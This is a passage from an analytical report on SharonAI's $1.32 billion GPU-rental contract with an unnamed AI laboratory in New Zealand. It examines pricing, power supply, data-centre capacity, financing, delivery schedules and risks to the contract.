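| Contract | Average payment per year | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's guaranteed minimum, June | $813 million | 40,000 GB300s | $2.32 |
| ESDS, April | $250 million | 8,200 B300s | $3.48 |
| New Zealand, July | $264 million | About 7,000 (estimate) | $4.31 (estimate) |

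On the central estimate, the laboratory is paying 24% more per GPU-hour than ESDS. It would still pay 8% more if the cluster had 8,000 GPUs, and the two prices would match at nearly 8,700.

Dividing by megawatts instead of GPUs gives a similar result and avoids using the GPU count, which is the least certain number. The New Zealand contract comes to about $19 million per megawatt per year. The contracts that SharonAI had signed by the end of June with customers other than Nvidia average about $15 million, and Nvidia's minimum is about $11 million. SharonAI seems to have got a better price in New Zealand than before, but the customers aren't all buying the same thing.

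Storage accounts for some of the difference. ESDS gets about 2.2 petabytes for every 1,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the New Zealand ratio. For storage alone to explain the 83-cent gap, SharonAI would have to charge about $77 a month for each extra terabyte (a thousandth of a petabyte). Ordinary cloud storage costs much less, but AI clusters need faster, more expensive equipment. Storage may therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all.

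The chips may differ too. ESDS is renting B300s, but if the New Zealand cluster uses GB300s, the laboratory is also paying for Nvidia CPUs and much larger groups of tightly linked GPUs, which are valuable for the biggest models.

Prices were also rising while SharonAI negotiated. Manning said in August that the GPU shortage had let the company raise its hourly price step by step. ESDS signed in April, more than three months before the New Zealand announcement, and may simply have bought earlier in a rising market.

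Some of the higher price could also be compensation for credit risk, since a supplier should charge more when a buyer might not pay. SharonAI has not said whether the laboratory must provide letters of credit, as ESDS must.

Nvidia's $2.32 is a guaranteed minimum, while the laboratory's $4.31 is a price a customer has agreed to pay. If SharonAI could rent out the Nvidia-backed GPUs at the New Zealand price, that price would have to fall by about 46% before Nvidia had to pay anything. A fall of that size is possible over six years as newer chips replace these, but in mid-2026 the guaranteed minimum was far below the market price.

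An analyst from Lucid Capital Markets asked in August whether SharonAI was discussing prices above $4 for the Nvidia-backed capacity. Manning pointed to the contract he had just signed and said he expected strong pricing to continue through the year.

### The shares and the analysts

SharonAI's shares stood at $62.34 when MarketBeat updated its page on 20 July, two trading days after the announcement. They had fallen 2% in the latest session. One small fall is weak evidence of what investors thought about the contract, but it contrasts with April, when the shares rose by as much as 23.7%, to $28.12, on the day of the ESDS news.

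The ESDS contract was worth several times SharonAI's market value, according to Capital Brief, and was the company's first contract near that size. By July the share price had more than doubled and investors had seen two more large deals, one with Nvidia. They may well have come to expect such announcements. SharonAI had also told them in May that it was looking for customers for its New Zealand capacity.

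Barchart's *Sharon AI Sends Massive Market Signal With $1.32 Billion Deal* enthusiastically presented the contract as a sign that demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply. Of the four analysts Barchart counted as covering the shares, three rated them a "Strong Buy" and one a "Hold". Their average price target was $110, 76% above the price at the time. These opinions were about the whole company, and Barchart didn't report that any of the four had changed a rating or a target because of the New Zealand agreement.

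Converge Digest was more cautious. It took the 116 MW of contracted capacity as a sign of strong demand, without mentioning that Nvidia's guarantee accounted for most of it. But it expected investors to want more detail about the customer, deployment schedule, financing and milestones. When Manning spoke about the contract in August, he discussed storage and the take-or-pay clause but answered none of these questions.

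## Why New Zealand: power, buildings and cables

When Manning announced the agreement, he cited New Zealand's "established data centre infrastructure and future growth potential", The Tech Capital reported. The existing infrastructure matters more for this contract because SharonAI wants revenue within a year of signing, so it needs buildings that already have power.

### Room in the existing buildings

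The Boston Consulting Group's *Data centres as strategic infrastructure* (February 2026) estimates that New Zealand had about 125 MW of data center capacity at the start of 2026, or 0.15% of the world total outside China. SharonAI's cluster, at an estimated 14 MW, would use the equivalent of about 11% of New Zealand's capacity.

Auckland is the main data center hub because it has the most customers and is close to where most undersea cables land, according to Bill Bennett's *Data centres in New Zealand*. Wellington and Christchurch have smaller sites. CDC, an Australian and New Zealand operator, has by far the most capacity. It runs 98 MW on two Auckland campuses and has room for another 126 MW there, according to BCG's *New Zealand* (2026), an August follow-up to the February study. Datacom's Orbit data center, also in Auckland, has 10 MW, which is less than SharonAI probably needs. Microsoft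 opened a campus in the city in 2024, and Spark, a telecommunications company, also runs data centers.

These totals cover every kind of computing, so they don't show how much capacity would suit dense racks of GPUs. If SharonAI installs GB300s, each rack of 72 GPUs will need roughly 140 kilowatts, more than ten times what an ordinary server rack uses. About 7,000 GPUs would fit in fewer than 100 racks, so floor space is unlikely to be a problem. But the building must bring a lot of power and cooling liquid to a small area. CDC's Auckland campuses already have closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. This cooling and the company's size make CDC an obvious candidate to host the cluster, but SharonAI has not named its landlord.

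SharonAI also has competition for rented data center space. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the world's largest cloud companies, halted construction in Auckland in 2023 and opened its data centers there in September 2025, according to RNZ's *Christopher Luxon hypes Amazon data centre opening* (2025). Dowell's *AI data centre boom* (2026) reports that AWS has since dropped its plan for a large building of its own and is expanding through colocation, which means renting space in other companies' data centers.

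### Electricity in wet and dry years

New Zealand generated 44,140 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity in 2025, and 88.5% of it came from renewable sources, up from 85.5% in 2024, according to MBIE, the government's business ministry. MBIE's *June 2026 summary* (2026) shows that the renewable share was 92% in the second quarter of 2026, the third quarter in a row above 90%.

Much of the variation comes from rainfall, because hydroelectric stations supply about half of the country's power. When the lakes run low, generators burn more coal and gas, as they did in the dry winter of 2024. The renewable share rose from 83.2% in the first quarter of 2025 to 94.5% a year later, according to MBIE's *Renewable generation surges as solar shines* (2026). Good rainfall and new solar and wind capacity both contributed to the increase.

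The backup for dry years is also changing. New Zealand's gas supply fell to a record low in 2025, while the coal stockpile at the Huntly power station passed a million tonnes, the most since 2012, according to MBIE's *Energy in New Zealand 2026* (2026). The country will therefore probably rely heavily on coal in the next dry winter, and a data center that runs all year will add to electricity demand.

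SharonAI's share of that demand would be small. A load of 14 MW running all year uses:

14 MW × 8,760 hours = about 123 GWh

That is 0.28% of the electricity New Zealand generated in 2025, or roughly what 15,000 to 20,000 households use. The 14 MW figure is an estimate, and if it excludes cooling and other overheads, the share could be 0.3% to 0.4%.

In August, BCG put the price of a long-term contract for firmed renewable power, which guarantees a steady supply whatever the weather, at NZ$100 to NZ$130 per megawatt-hour, up from NZ$90 to NZ$120 in February. But the price of wholesale futures, contracts for power in later years, fell by 25% to 35% between December 2025 and July 2026.

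At the August contract price, 123 GWh of electricity would cost about NZ$12 million to NZ$16 million (US$7 million to US$9 million) a year, excluding network charges. That is about 3% of the laboratory's average annual payment. Even at twice the price, electricity would be a minor expense compared with the GPUs.

Cheap electricity is therefore unlikely to have been the main attraction. Getting enough power soon matters far more. BCG estimates that a new grid connection takes one to three years in New Zealand, compared with two to more than five in other developed countries. SharonAI can mostly avoid the wait in New Zealand.

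Crossland (2026) argued in *Data centres are power hungry* that AI data centers could support a cleaner and more flexible grid. A training run could in principle pause when power is short. But a GPU that rents for about $4.31 an hour uses only 12 to 15 cents of electricity in that time, so the customer would have little reason to stop work in a dry winter unless someone paid it a great deal.

### Distance and undersea cables

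The Tasman Global Access cable runs 2,288 kilometers from Raglan, on New Zealand's west coast, to Sydney, according to DLA Piper's *The power behind the long white cloud* (2025). Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through glass fiber, so a signal needs at least 23 milliseconds to get there and back. The United States is several times farther away, so the round trip takes longer.

BCG sorted computing tasks by the delay they can tolerate. New Zealand can serve its own users and Australia's east coast when a task needs an answer within 50 milliseconds, and the wider Asia-Pacific region when a task can wait up to 200 milliseconds. It can serve customers anywhere when a task tolerates longer delays, as BCG judged that training AI models does.

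A model can be trained far from its developer because the GPUs constantly exchange results inside the cluster, over cables a few meters long. The developer mainly sends in the training data at the start and collects saved copies of the model later, so an extra fifth of a second of delay across the Pacific hardly matters. Delay would be a serious problem if half the GPUs were in Sydney, so SharonAI can't easily combine its New Zealand and Australian sites for a single training run.

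In a live service, every request has to travel from the user to the GPUs and back. Pauses before each reply make a voice assistant irritating to talk to. An extra fifth of a second matters much less when a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer, and hardly at all when an AI agent works alone for an hour. BCG estimates that training makes up about a third of the demand for generative AI computing, and New Zealand could also serve a good part of the rest.

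Filling the cluster's storage, about 70 petabytes for 7,000 GPUs, would take 65 days over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. It therefore makes sense to keep plenty of data beside the GPUs, which may be one reason the laboratory wanted so much storage.

New Zealand has four international cables in service and four more in development, by BCG's count. They connect the country to Australia and the United States, but all the existing ones land in or near Auckland, where a serious accident or natural disaster could damage several at once. That would immediately cut off users of a live service, while a training run could continue on the data already in the building.

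### Datagrid's new site in Southland

Datagrid, a Singaporean-owned developer, is trying to build what it calls New Zealand's first "AI factory" at Makarewa, near Invercargill in the far south. Rémi Galasso and Malcolm Dick founded the company in 2021. It first planned a 150 MW data center costing NZ$1 billion, according to *Datagrid takes their carbon neutral vision south*, published by NZTE, the government's trade agency. The first phase is now 280 MW in six halls, costing about NZ$3.5 billion, according to SubTel Forum's *Datagrid Begins Southland Data Center Construction* (2026).

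| | SharonAI's New Zealand agreement | Datagrid's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 14 MW (estimate) | 280 MW |
| Site | Existing data centers | 49 hectares of rural land |
| Grid connection | Already in the building | New substation |
| Paying customer | One, unnamed | None announced from the AI industry |
| Expected start | First half of 2027 | 2028 |

Three local councils approved the data center in March 2026, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *Southland's first 'AI factory' data centre gets go-ahead* (2026). An independent commissioner later decided not to review the resource consent conditions (Otago Daily Times, *Datagrid resource consent conditions not to be reviewed, independent commissioner decides*).

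Datagrid also has permission to land a cable at Oreti Beach, which would be the South Island's first direct international link. The cable is part of the Tasman Ring Network, a 6,000-kilometer system that Datagrid is developing with the network company Chorus to connect Invercargill, Greymouth, New Plymouth and Auckland with Sydney and Melbourne. *Datagrid Receives Approval for New Zealand's First AI Factory* (Raymond, 2026) adds that the domestic route would avoid the earthquake fault zone around Wellington. The network would also give New Zealand an international route that doesn't depend on Auckland.

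Earthworks had begun by August. SubTel Forum reported that the foundation platform, cable landing station and substation were expected to be completed by the end of 2026. W.Media's *Datagrid inks equipment supply deal for 360MVA substation* (2026) gave late 2027 as the target for commissioning the substation. The later date is more plausible because Datagrid only signed the substation's equipment agreement in August.

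Funding is much less advanced. In July, the power company Mercury bought a minority stake for NZ$53 million, about 1.5% of the project's cost. Mercury has also given Datagrid an option to buy 140 MW of power for 15 years, enough for half of the first phase. As of August, Datagrid had not made its final investment decision.

Datagrid's NZ$3.5 billion figure is about US$7 million per megawatt. BCG estimates that a large campus costs US$7 million to US$9 million per megawatt to build without chips, so Datagrid's figure probably covers little or none of the computing equipment. Its customers, or a neocloud like SharonAI, would have to supply that equipment.

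SharonAI has avoided all this work by using existing buildings, but these have limited room for growth. A few more contracts of this size would need power equal to at least a third of the country's current data center capacity, most of which already serves other customers. Further growth would depend on CDC's extensions or on new sites such as Datagrid's. CDC and the power company Contact Energy are also exploring a 250 MW data center on the site of a retired gas-fired power station in Taranaki.

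### Boston Consulting Group's forecasts

In February, BCG's main scenario was 600 MW of new capacity by 2035, half for domestic users and half for export. It estimated that this would create up to NZ$70 billion of economic activity over ten years. In August, BCG raised these figures to 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, and up to NZ$120 billion.

The increase is larger than it looks because BCG also moved the date earlier. It now describes 1 GW as possible by 2030. Its February scenario had only about 325 MW of new capacity by that year, so its 2030 figure has roughly tripled in six months.

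Neither study names a client who commissioned it. In July, Invest New Zealand, the government agency that attracts foreign investors, was already promoting one of the August study's main figures, NZ$25 billion to NZ$35 billion of private investment. BCG also recommended that the industry set up a body to promote New Zealand abroad. The studies are best read as arguments for building data centers, although BCG shows enough of its working for readers to check the calculations.

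The NZ$70 billion is the top of a range that starts at NZ$50.6 billion. BCG calculated it by adding up spending:

| Spending to 2035 | NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| Building data centers | 8.6–11.4 |
| Building power generation for them | 4.3–5.3 |
| Buying computers | 8.2–13.6 |
| Maintenance and electricity | 10.1–14.1 |
| Extra business for suppliers | 19.4–25.4 |
| Total | 50.6–69.8 |

BCG's total measures gross spending, not how much richer New Zealanders would be. It includes the purchase price of the computers, although BCG assumed they would all come from abroad and left them out when it estimated the extra business for local suppliers. Most of the money spent on them would go overseas. The total also doesn't allow for what the electricians and power stations involved would otherwise have been doing.

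BCG cited SharonAI's agreement in August as evidence for the higher forecast. The agreement shows that an overseas AI company will pay a good price for GPUs in New Zealand, which was much less certain in February. But its 14 MW is 1.4% of 1 GW and needs no new campus. BCG's stronger evidence was the applications to Transpower, which runs the national grid. Of 30 data center developers who had expressed interest in a connection, 11 had reached the assessment or design stage, with a combined load of 1 GW. Datagrid accounted for 300 MW of this, and developers can still withdraw.

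In its February study, BCG also warned that the power projects then under construction or approved would barely cover New Zealand's other needs until 2030. Data centers would leave a gap of 1.4 to 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, or about 3% to 8% of what the country generated in 2025. A wind farm or geothermal station can take three to six years to deliver, compared with two or three for a data center. BCG was more confident by August, when it counted 4.9 terawatt-hours of approved projects waiting for customers, though these still had to be built.

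### Who would benefit

Datagrid has not said who its customers will be. Mark Laurence, who runs an AI training company, thinks Datagrid's output would go overseas by cable, Gee reported in *Who gains from Southland's massive new AI data centre?* A 2025 official briefing named the University of Otago as an expected anchor tenant, but a university is unlikely to use all 280 MW.

Angus Dowell, who studies the data center industry at the University of Auckland, objects that New Zealand could supply the land, power and buildings while foreign companies keep the profitable work. In *Why having an AI hub is no guarantee of wealth* (2026), he compared the result to "a well-powered refrigerator for the global AI economy". He also argued that big technology companies had cut their New Zealand tax by paying fees to related companies abroad, and that smaller local providers were turning to land and construction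 because they could not compete on cloud services.

SharonAI's agreement fits this description quite well. New Zealand will earn rent, electricity payments and some wages, and part of the rent may go to foreign owners. But the country is giving up very little, since SharonAI is using existing buildings and less than 1% of the electricity. Dowell's objection is stronger against a project of Datagrid's size.

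Every estimate of lasting jobs is small. In February, BCG estimated about 50 jobs per 100 MW. In August it doubled that to about 100, but the new figure included indirect jobs, and BCG also argued that new AI data centers need more specialists. At those rates, SharonAI's cluster would support 7 to 14 jobs, some of which existing staff may fill. Datagrid promised at least 25 lasting jobs from an earlier, smaller plan for 150 MW. It now expects more than 1,200 jobs during construction.

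Datagrid also estimates that it will add about NZ$60 million a year to New Zealand's GDP, according to the Southland Business Chamber. That is modest for a NZ$3.5 billion building that would use around 6% of the country's electricity.

Power prices are the most serious worry. In Science Media Centre's *Powerful new data centre approved in Southland*, the computer scientist Ulrich Speidel said that Datagrid and the Tiwai Point aluminum smelter could leave much less southern hydropower to send north. Northern power stations might then have to burn more fossil fuel. The hydrologist Daniel Collins raised concerns about dry winters. The electrical engineer Nirmal Nair was less worried and thought current and planned generation could support AI data centers over the next few years.

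Transpower is also confident that the grid can supply Datagrid, and says a large confirmed customer encourages investors to build wind and solar farms. BCG makes the same argument, and found no close link between growth in electricity use and retail prices across US states from 2019 to 2025. However, its February study reported that a capacity charge on the grid serving Pennsylvania and nearby states rose almost tenfold in one year, partly because of data centers. These findings are compatible because prices rise when demand increases before supply does. Whether that happens in New Zealand depends on how quickly new generation follows Datagrid and any similar projects. SharonAI's cluster is too small to have much effect alone.

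These concerns reached national politics in July, when the Green Party called for a one-year pause on approvals for new AI data centers. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon rejected the idea as "alarmist". The pause would probably not have stopped SharonAI from installing GPUs in a building that already had approval.

### How sovereign the computing is

Some coverage called this agreement "sovereign", which can refer to where the data is, whose laws apply, who owns the equipment or who decides how to use it.

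Data in SharonAI's cluster can stay in New Zealand, under the country's privacy law. The European Union recognizes that law as adequate, which makes it easier to bring European personal data there. According to BCG, Australia doesn't have this recognition, so a laboratory with European customers might have some reason to prefer New Zealand.

The computing capacity is foreign-owned and foreign-controlled. SharonAI is Australian-run and has a US parent company, so courts in both countries can make demands of it wherever its servers are. The laboratory has reserved the capacity for five years and decides what runs there. A New Zealand hospital or university would have no right to use these GPUs, even in an emergency.

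Worries about foreign ownership have led to growing calls in New Zealand for local control of data, including from Māori organizations that want a say over data about their own people, according to DLA Piper. The government is stricter with its own secrets, keeping some of its most sensitive information in a data center controlled by an intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), on an air force base in Auckland, according to GCSB's *All-of-Government data centre opened at Whenuapai ceremony*.

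In August, the industry group DataCentres New Zealand argued that the country should build more capacity at home instead of relying heavily on processing abroad (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand data centre strategy backs AI expansion*). SharonAI's agreement adds capacity at home but reserves it for a foreign customer. It would make New Zealand less dependent on computing abroad only if SharonAI later installed more GPUs for local users or the laboratory shared some of its GPUs with them.

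## From signature to payment: how the contract earns money

The laboratory made a five-year commitment to SharonAI when it signed in July 2026, but the signing brought in no revenue. SharonAI still has to buy the GPUs, install them in New Zealand and get the laboratory to accept them. The agreement's terms are not public, so the best guide to them is the general model that Manning described to investors in May and August.

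### The contract cycle

SharonAI designs a cluster before it has a customer, according to MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). It works with the data center operator and the hardware makers to design the cluster for a particular space, then looks for a customer whose needs fit the design. SharonAI and the customer agree the main terms in a non-binding term sheet, then turn them into a master services agreement.

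On Sharon AI's August call, Manning used an example to explain what happens next:

1. In month one, the customer signs and prepays part of the price. This helps SharonAI order the GPUs and network equipment.
2. The hardware arrives within three to four months. SharonAI makes its final payment to the suppliers on delivery.
3. Installation and configuration take two to four weeks.
4. From about month five, SharonAI records revenue every month for the reserved capacity until the term ends.

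SharonAI hands much of this work to World Wide Technology, a US company that buys, tests and installs its equipment across the Asia-Pacific region.

The prepayment is not yet revenue, because SharonAI still owes the customer the computing. If the New Zealand laboratory prepaid 10%, or $132 million, and SharonAI credited that evenly against five years of bills, the laboratory would pay $19.8 million a month while SharonAI recorded $22 million a month in revenue.

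### Acceptance and escrow

After installation comes customer acceptance, when the customer tests whether the cluster works as agreed. Sean notes that SharonAI can start billing only after the customer approves the cluster. On a training cluster, the tests need to cover the network as well as the chips.

A customer's acceptance can also release money from escrow, where a third party holds it until the two sides meet agreed conditions. SharonAI's *SharonAI Announces Delivery And Customer Acceptance Of An Initial AI Cloud Deployment* covers the first part of the $950 million contract with the technology company, whose acceptance released cash from escrow. Sean puts customer deposits across all of SharonAI's contracts at about $0.8 billion, typically held in escrow until the customer accepts each cluster.

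Escrow protects the customer if SharonAI fails to deliver and assures SharonAI that the money exists. But SharonAI can't spend that money on GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with Manning's explanation that prepayments reduce the company's own upfront spending. Perhaps some customers pay part of the deposit directly and put the rest in escrow. If the whole deposit goes into escrow, SharonAI has to pay its suppliers in full before it receives any of it. That helps explain why SharonAI raised about $2.2 billion before it had much revenue.

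### The New Zealand schedule

Manning's model would have the New Zealand cluster earning money before the end of 2026:

| Step | Manning's model | Counted from 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and prepayment | Month one | July |
| Hardware delivered | Within three to four months | Mid-October to mid-November |
| Installation finished | Two to four weeks later | End of October to mid-December |
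| Monthly revenue starts | About month five | November or December |

Sharon AI instead expects revenue to start across the first and second quarters of 2027. The last part of the cluster could start earning more than six months later than the model implies. In May, Manning gave a wider range of three to seven months from signature to handover. That range ends in mid-February 2027, which allows for a start early in the first quarter but not in the second.

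SharonAI has not explained the slower schedule. In May, Manning said GPUs were taking 12 to 14 weeks to arrive and network equipment a little longer, so ordinary delivery times don't explain it. A storage shortage is also unlikely. By May, SharonAI had already bought enough storage for about 70,000 GPUs. It later expanded its commitment with the storage company VAST Data to 600 petabytes, of which the New Zealand cluster would need roughly 70.

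The building is a more likely explanation. This is SharonAI's first site in the country, and the operator may have to add liquid cooling for the GPUs and air cooling for the extra storage. SharonAI will also be busy elsewhere, since Manning said it would install the 40,000 GPUs in the Nvidia program during the first half of 2027, when the New Zealand cluster is due to start.

Even so, the schedule is quick compared with building a data center from scratch. IREN, a bitcoin miner turned AI cloud company that builds its own data centers, took about 14 months to go from earthworks to a working GPU cluster at its Horizon 1 site, according to JRJ's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). IREN compared this with an industry average of 18 months to build a 50-megawatt (MW) data center without GPUs.

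### What the cluster might cost

In May, Manning gave a figure of $39 million per megawatt, including one-off data center charges. At that rate, a 14 MW cluster would cost $546 million, or about $78,000 for each of an estimated 7,000 GPUs. The laboratory's payments would reach that total in a little over two years.

SharonAI has not published separate prices for the GPU systems and the network. On the May call, a Cantor Fitzgerald analyst suggested that the ESDS and technology company contracts would require about $700 million of spending on GPUs. If those contracts cover about 14,400 GPUs, an estimate based on their values, that is about $49,000 per GPU. The GPU systems would then make up around three fifths of the cost, and networking, storage and preparing the building would make up the rest. This split is very rough because it relies on both an analyst's guess and an estimated number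 of GPUs.

The New Zealand cluster may cost more than $39 million per megawatt. It has three times the usual storage, and IREN told investors in November that memory and solid-state drives were scarce and that it expected GPU prices to keep rising. The estimate below therefore uses Manning's figure unchanged in the low case and raises it by 10% in the middle case and 20% in the high case.

SharonAI has not disclosed its data center rent, but it can be estimated from the costs the landlord has to recover. Cleary Gottlieb put the cost of an AI data center without computers at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt. Assuming the landlord charges 15% to 20% of that each year, the rent would be $1.2 million to $2.8 million per megawatt a year. For electricity, the estimate uses low, middle and high figures of $7 million, $12 million and $18 million a year. The low figure leaves out network charges,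 and the high one is about twice the contract price in New Zealand.

SharonAI's June convertible notes pay 4.75%. In October it obtained $356 million of GPU-backed debt at a fixed 9.95%, according to Sina Finance's *SHARONAI：SHARON AI获得3.56亿美元GPU* (2026). The second rate is the better guide to the cost of a loan for chips, because the rate on the convertible notes understates their cost: existing shareholders bear part of it if the lenders convert. The low case uses 4.75% and the other two use 9.95%. All three assume that SharonAI borrows the whole cost of the equipment and repays it in equal monthly installments over five years.

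| Five-year cost, in millions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of cluster | 13 MW | 14 MW | 15 MW |
| Equipment and preparation | $507 | $601 | $702 |
| Data center rent | $78 | $135 | $210 |
| Electricity | $35 | $60 | $90 |
| Interest | $61 | $152 | $178 |
| Total | $681 | $948 | $1,180 |
| Left from $1,320 | $639 | $372 | $140 |

The contract covers these costs in all three cases. From the money left over, SharonAI must also pay for staff, software, repairs, insurance, head office and tax, and it has disclosed none of these expenses for New Zealand. In the high case, another $28 million a year of expenses would use up the remainder. Based on this estimate, a loss on the contract looks unlikely if the laboratory pays on time, but the estimate can't show whether SharonAI will earn a lot or very little.

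In the middle case, the contract brings in about $225 million a year after rent and electricity. SharonAI would recover the price of the equipment in about two years and eight months, before interest. Until then, the company depends heavily on the laboratory continuing to pay.

### Late delivery

Once the laboratory has accepted the whole cluster, the contract should bring in:

$1.32 billion ÷ 60 months = $22 million a month

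A three-month delay to the whole cluster would therefore postpone $66 million. If SharonAI delivered two equal halves and only one was three months late, the figure would be $33 million.

Whether SharonAI eventually gets that money depends mainly on how the agreement defines the five years. If they run from acceptance, every payment comes three months later and the total remains $1.32 billion. If the agreement ends on a fixed date, SharonAI loses the first three months' payments. The laboratory may also be entitled to compensation, or to cancel if SharonAI misses a final deadline. A right to cancel would matter far more than the $66 million because it would put the whole contract at risk. SharonAI disclosed a delivery deadline for ESDS but has not disclosed one for New Zealand.

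A delay costs money even if SharonAI loses no revenue. In the middle case, it would owe about $7 million a month in interest and rent once it has bought the GPUs and started renting the space. A three-month delay would cost roughly $22 million.

In August an analyst asked what could delay SharonAI's revenue, and Manning named hardware delivery and data center readiness. IREN's experience with Microsoft shows that a customer can also cause a delay after the hardware has arrived.

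IREN delivered Horizon 1 to Microsoft in August 2026. Microsoft then asked it to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that 200 MW of capacity could serve the latest AI models. In November, IREN's co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said delivery would move to January 2027 and could well slip to the end of February. IREN also pushed back its target of having its contracts bring in more than $4 billion a year by the end of 2026.

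Roberts told investors that the changes mostly involved new cables and labor, that the added capital cost was immaterial, and that IREN would owe no penalties. His reply is reassuring about the risk of losing the contract, since Microsoft still wanted the capacity and was asking for a better network. It is less reassuring about cash, because interest comes due during the two months that revenue is delayed.

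IREN's shares fell 17% on the day of the results, before the call. Investors were selling shares in AI infrastructure companies generally, and Reuters had reported that Microsoft was looking more closely at its projects with neoclouds. IREN's shares recovered some of the loss after the call, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

A similar request would probably take less work in New Zealand, where the cluster is about a fourteenth of the size, but SharonAI would find the wait harder to afford. IREN owns its buildings and had $5.8 billion in cash at the end of September, including $2.3 billion restricted to certain uses, while SharonAI has to pay rent. If the laboratory asked for changes, SharonAI would want the agreement to start the payments anyway or make the laboratory cover the rent and interest.

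Current prices give the laboratory a reason to tolerate a short delay. IREN's new five-year contracts brought in about $17 million per megawatt a year in the third quarter, and it signed others soon afterwards at $22 million. The New Zealand contract works out at about $19 million. If the laboratory canceled, it would probably have to pay more elsewhere and wait several months for another cluster. If prices later fell well below $19 million, a missed deadline would give the laboratory an excuse to renegotiate.

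### The laboratory's ability to pay

SharonAI mainly responds to worries about its customers by saying that its contracts are take-or-pay. These terms protect SharonAI if the laboratory's research needs change, but not if the laboratory runs out of money.

A deposit gives better protection. IREN's new five-year contracts include prepayments that cover about 90% of the cost of the GPUs, so the customer carries most of the risk. Roberts said customers with weaker credit usually prepay more.

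SharonAI's deposits seem to be smaller. The $0.8 billion in Sean's figures is about 17% of the value of its contracts with customers other than Nvidia. The same share of the New Zealand laboratory's contract would be about $224 million, or ten months of payments, though the real deposit could be much larger or smaller. How well the deposit protects SharonAI also depends on when SharonAI has to credit it. The protection shrinks throughout the contract if the deposit reduces every monthly bill, but if it covers the last ten months, it stays intact until those months begin.

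SharonAI could also rent the GPUs to someone else. Suppose the laboratory fails after two years and SharonAI has no deposit left. In the middle case, it would still owe about $360 million on the equipment. Over the next three years it would need:

- Loan repayments: $120 million a year
- Interest: $18 million a year on average
- Rent and electricity: $39 million a year

That is about $177 million a year, or $2.90 per GPU-hour if customers rent all 7,000 GPUs all the time. The laboratory's estimated price is $4.31, so SharonAI could accept a third less and still repay its lenders, but it would have nothing left for staff or profit. Nvidia guarantees a minimum of $2.32 in Australia but not in New Zealand. At that price, SharonAI would fall about $36 million a year short of its loan repayments.

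In late 2026, SharonAI could easily find a new customer at $2.90 if one badly run AI laboratory failed. But a laboratory is most likely to fail when investors have lost confidence in AI companies generally. Other laboratories would then be cutting their spending too, and rental prices could fall just as SharonAI needed a replacement.

Most of this risk would go away if a large technology company owned the customer or guaranteed its payments. SharonAI could show this without naming the customer, for example by disclosing the customer's credit rating or the size of any bank guarantee.

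### How long the GPUs keep their value

Newer chips do more work per dollar of electricity and rent, so old ones normally lose value. But Manning said on SharonAI's August call (SharonAI, 2026) that a GPU may have several useful years left when a contract ends. SharonAI can then sign another contract or rent the GPU out on demand.

This is more convincing for a three-year contract than for the five-year New Zealand contract. SharonAI expects a GPU to earn money for about six years, which leaves one year after the laboratory's contract ends. Even at Nvidia's minimum price of $2.32 an hour, renting out 7,000 GPUs for that year would bring in about $142 million before running costs. The cost estimate doesn't include that revenue.

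Manning gave four reasons why customers tend to renew. Moving petabytes of data to another provider is slow and expensive. Customers have adapted their software to SharonAI's system and would have to test it again elsewhere. A replacement cluster takes months to arrive. SharonAI can also offer existing customers early access to new Nvidia chips.

The New Zealand cluster's large storage capacity strengthens the point about data, but the laboratory will know years in advance when its contract ends, so it can start copying its data early. Early access to new chips gives the laboratory a reason to stay with SharonAI but not to keep renting the old GPUs.

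The best recent evidence for Manning's side comes from IREN, whose chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, said in November that customers had signed new multi-year contracts for H100s at twice the original price. Such long commitments to a four-year-old model are hard to reconcile with the view that GPUs become nearly worthless after three or four years.

However, IREN is selling these GPUs, and the price reflects a severe shortage, when customers pay more for old chips because they can't get new ones. IREN's short-term contracts were bringing in more than $40 million per megawatt a year, nearly twice its newest five-year price. Customers would hardly pay that much more for a short contract if they expected the shortage to last, but many evidently need computing now and expect it to be cheaper later.

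Supply will improve as Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, becomes available. IREN expected its first Vera Rubin chips at the end of 2026, and SharonAI was planning for late 2027 or early 2028. When the New Zealand contract ends in 2032, the cluster will be several generations old. Buildings with enough power may be scarcer than chips by then, and SharonAI might earn more by replacing the GPUs than by renewing the contract.

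Falling values hurt a neocloud most when its debt lasts longer than its contracts. In August, CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Unless it repays early, CoreWeave has to find new customers for older GPUs to cover the last two years.

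SharonAI can avoid this in New Zealand by matching a five-year loan to the five-year contract. As long as the laboratory kept paying, its payments would then repay the debt whatever happened to GPU prices. SharonAI has not said how it will finance the cluster, and its convertible notes aren't structured this way. The April notes fall due in 2031, before the New Zealand contract ends, and the June notes fall due a year later. If the lenders don't convert the notes into shares, SharonAI will have to repay them from savings or borrow again, and new lenders will want to know what GPUs of that age can still earn.

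## August to December 2026: deliveries and results

In early August, less than three weeks after announcing the New Zealand agreement, SharonAI signed a five-year take-or-pay contract worth $373 million with an unnamed "global AI platform". The customer will get 2,048 B300 GPUs, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Sharon AI lifts contract value to USD $8.8 billion*. Because the number of GPUs is public, the price needs no guesswork:

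$373 million ÷ (2,048 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 5 years) = $4.16 per GPU-hour

That fits Manning's description of "over $4". In April ESDS agreed to pay about $3.48 for the same model, so the price rose about 20% in four months. Part of the difference may be a volume discount, since ESDS ordered four times as many GPUs. Even so, this increase is better evidence of a rising market than the New Zealand price, which covers an unusual amount of storage and possibly a different chip.

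If $4.16 was a record, as Manning said, the New Zealand laboratory's $264 million a year should buy at least 7,200 GPUs, storage included.

### More space than customers

SharonAI also raised its secured capacity from 132 MW to 212 MW, but none of the increase was in New Zealand. On the company's August call, Manning said that all 80 MW was in Australia and came from a new data center partner, which he did not name. He thought the first part might be ready late in 2026 and was sure it would be ready by the first quarter of 2027.

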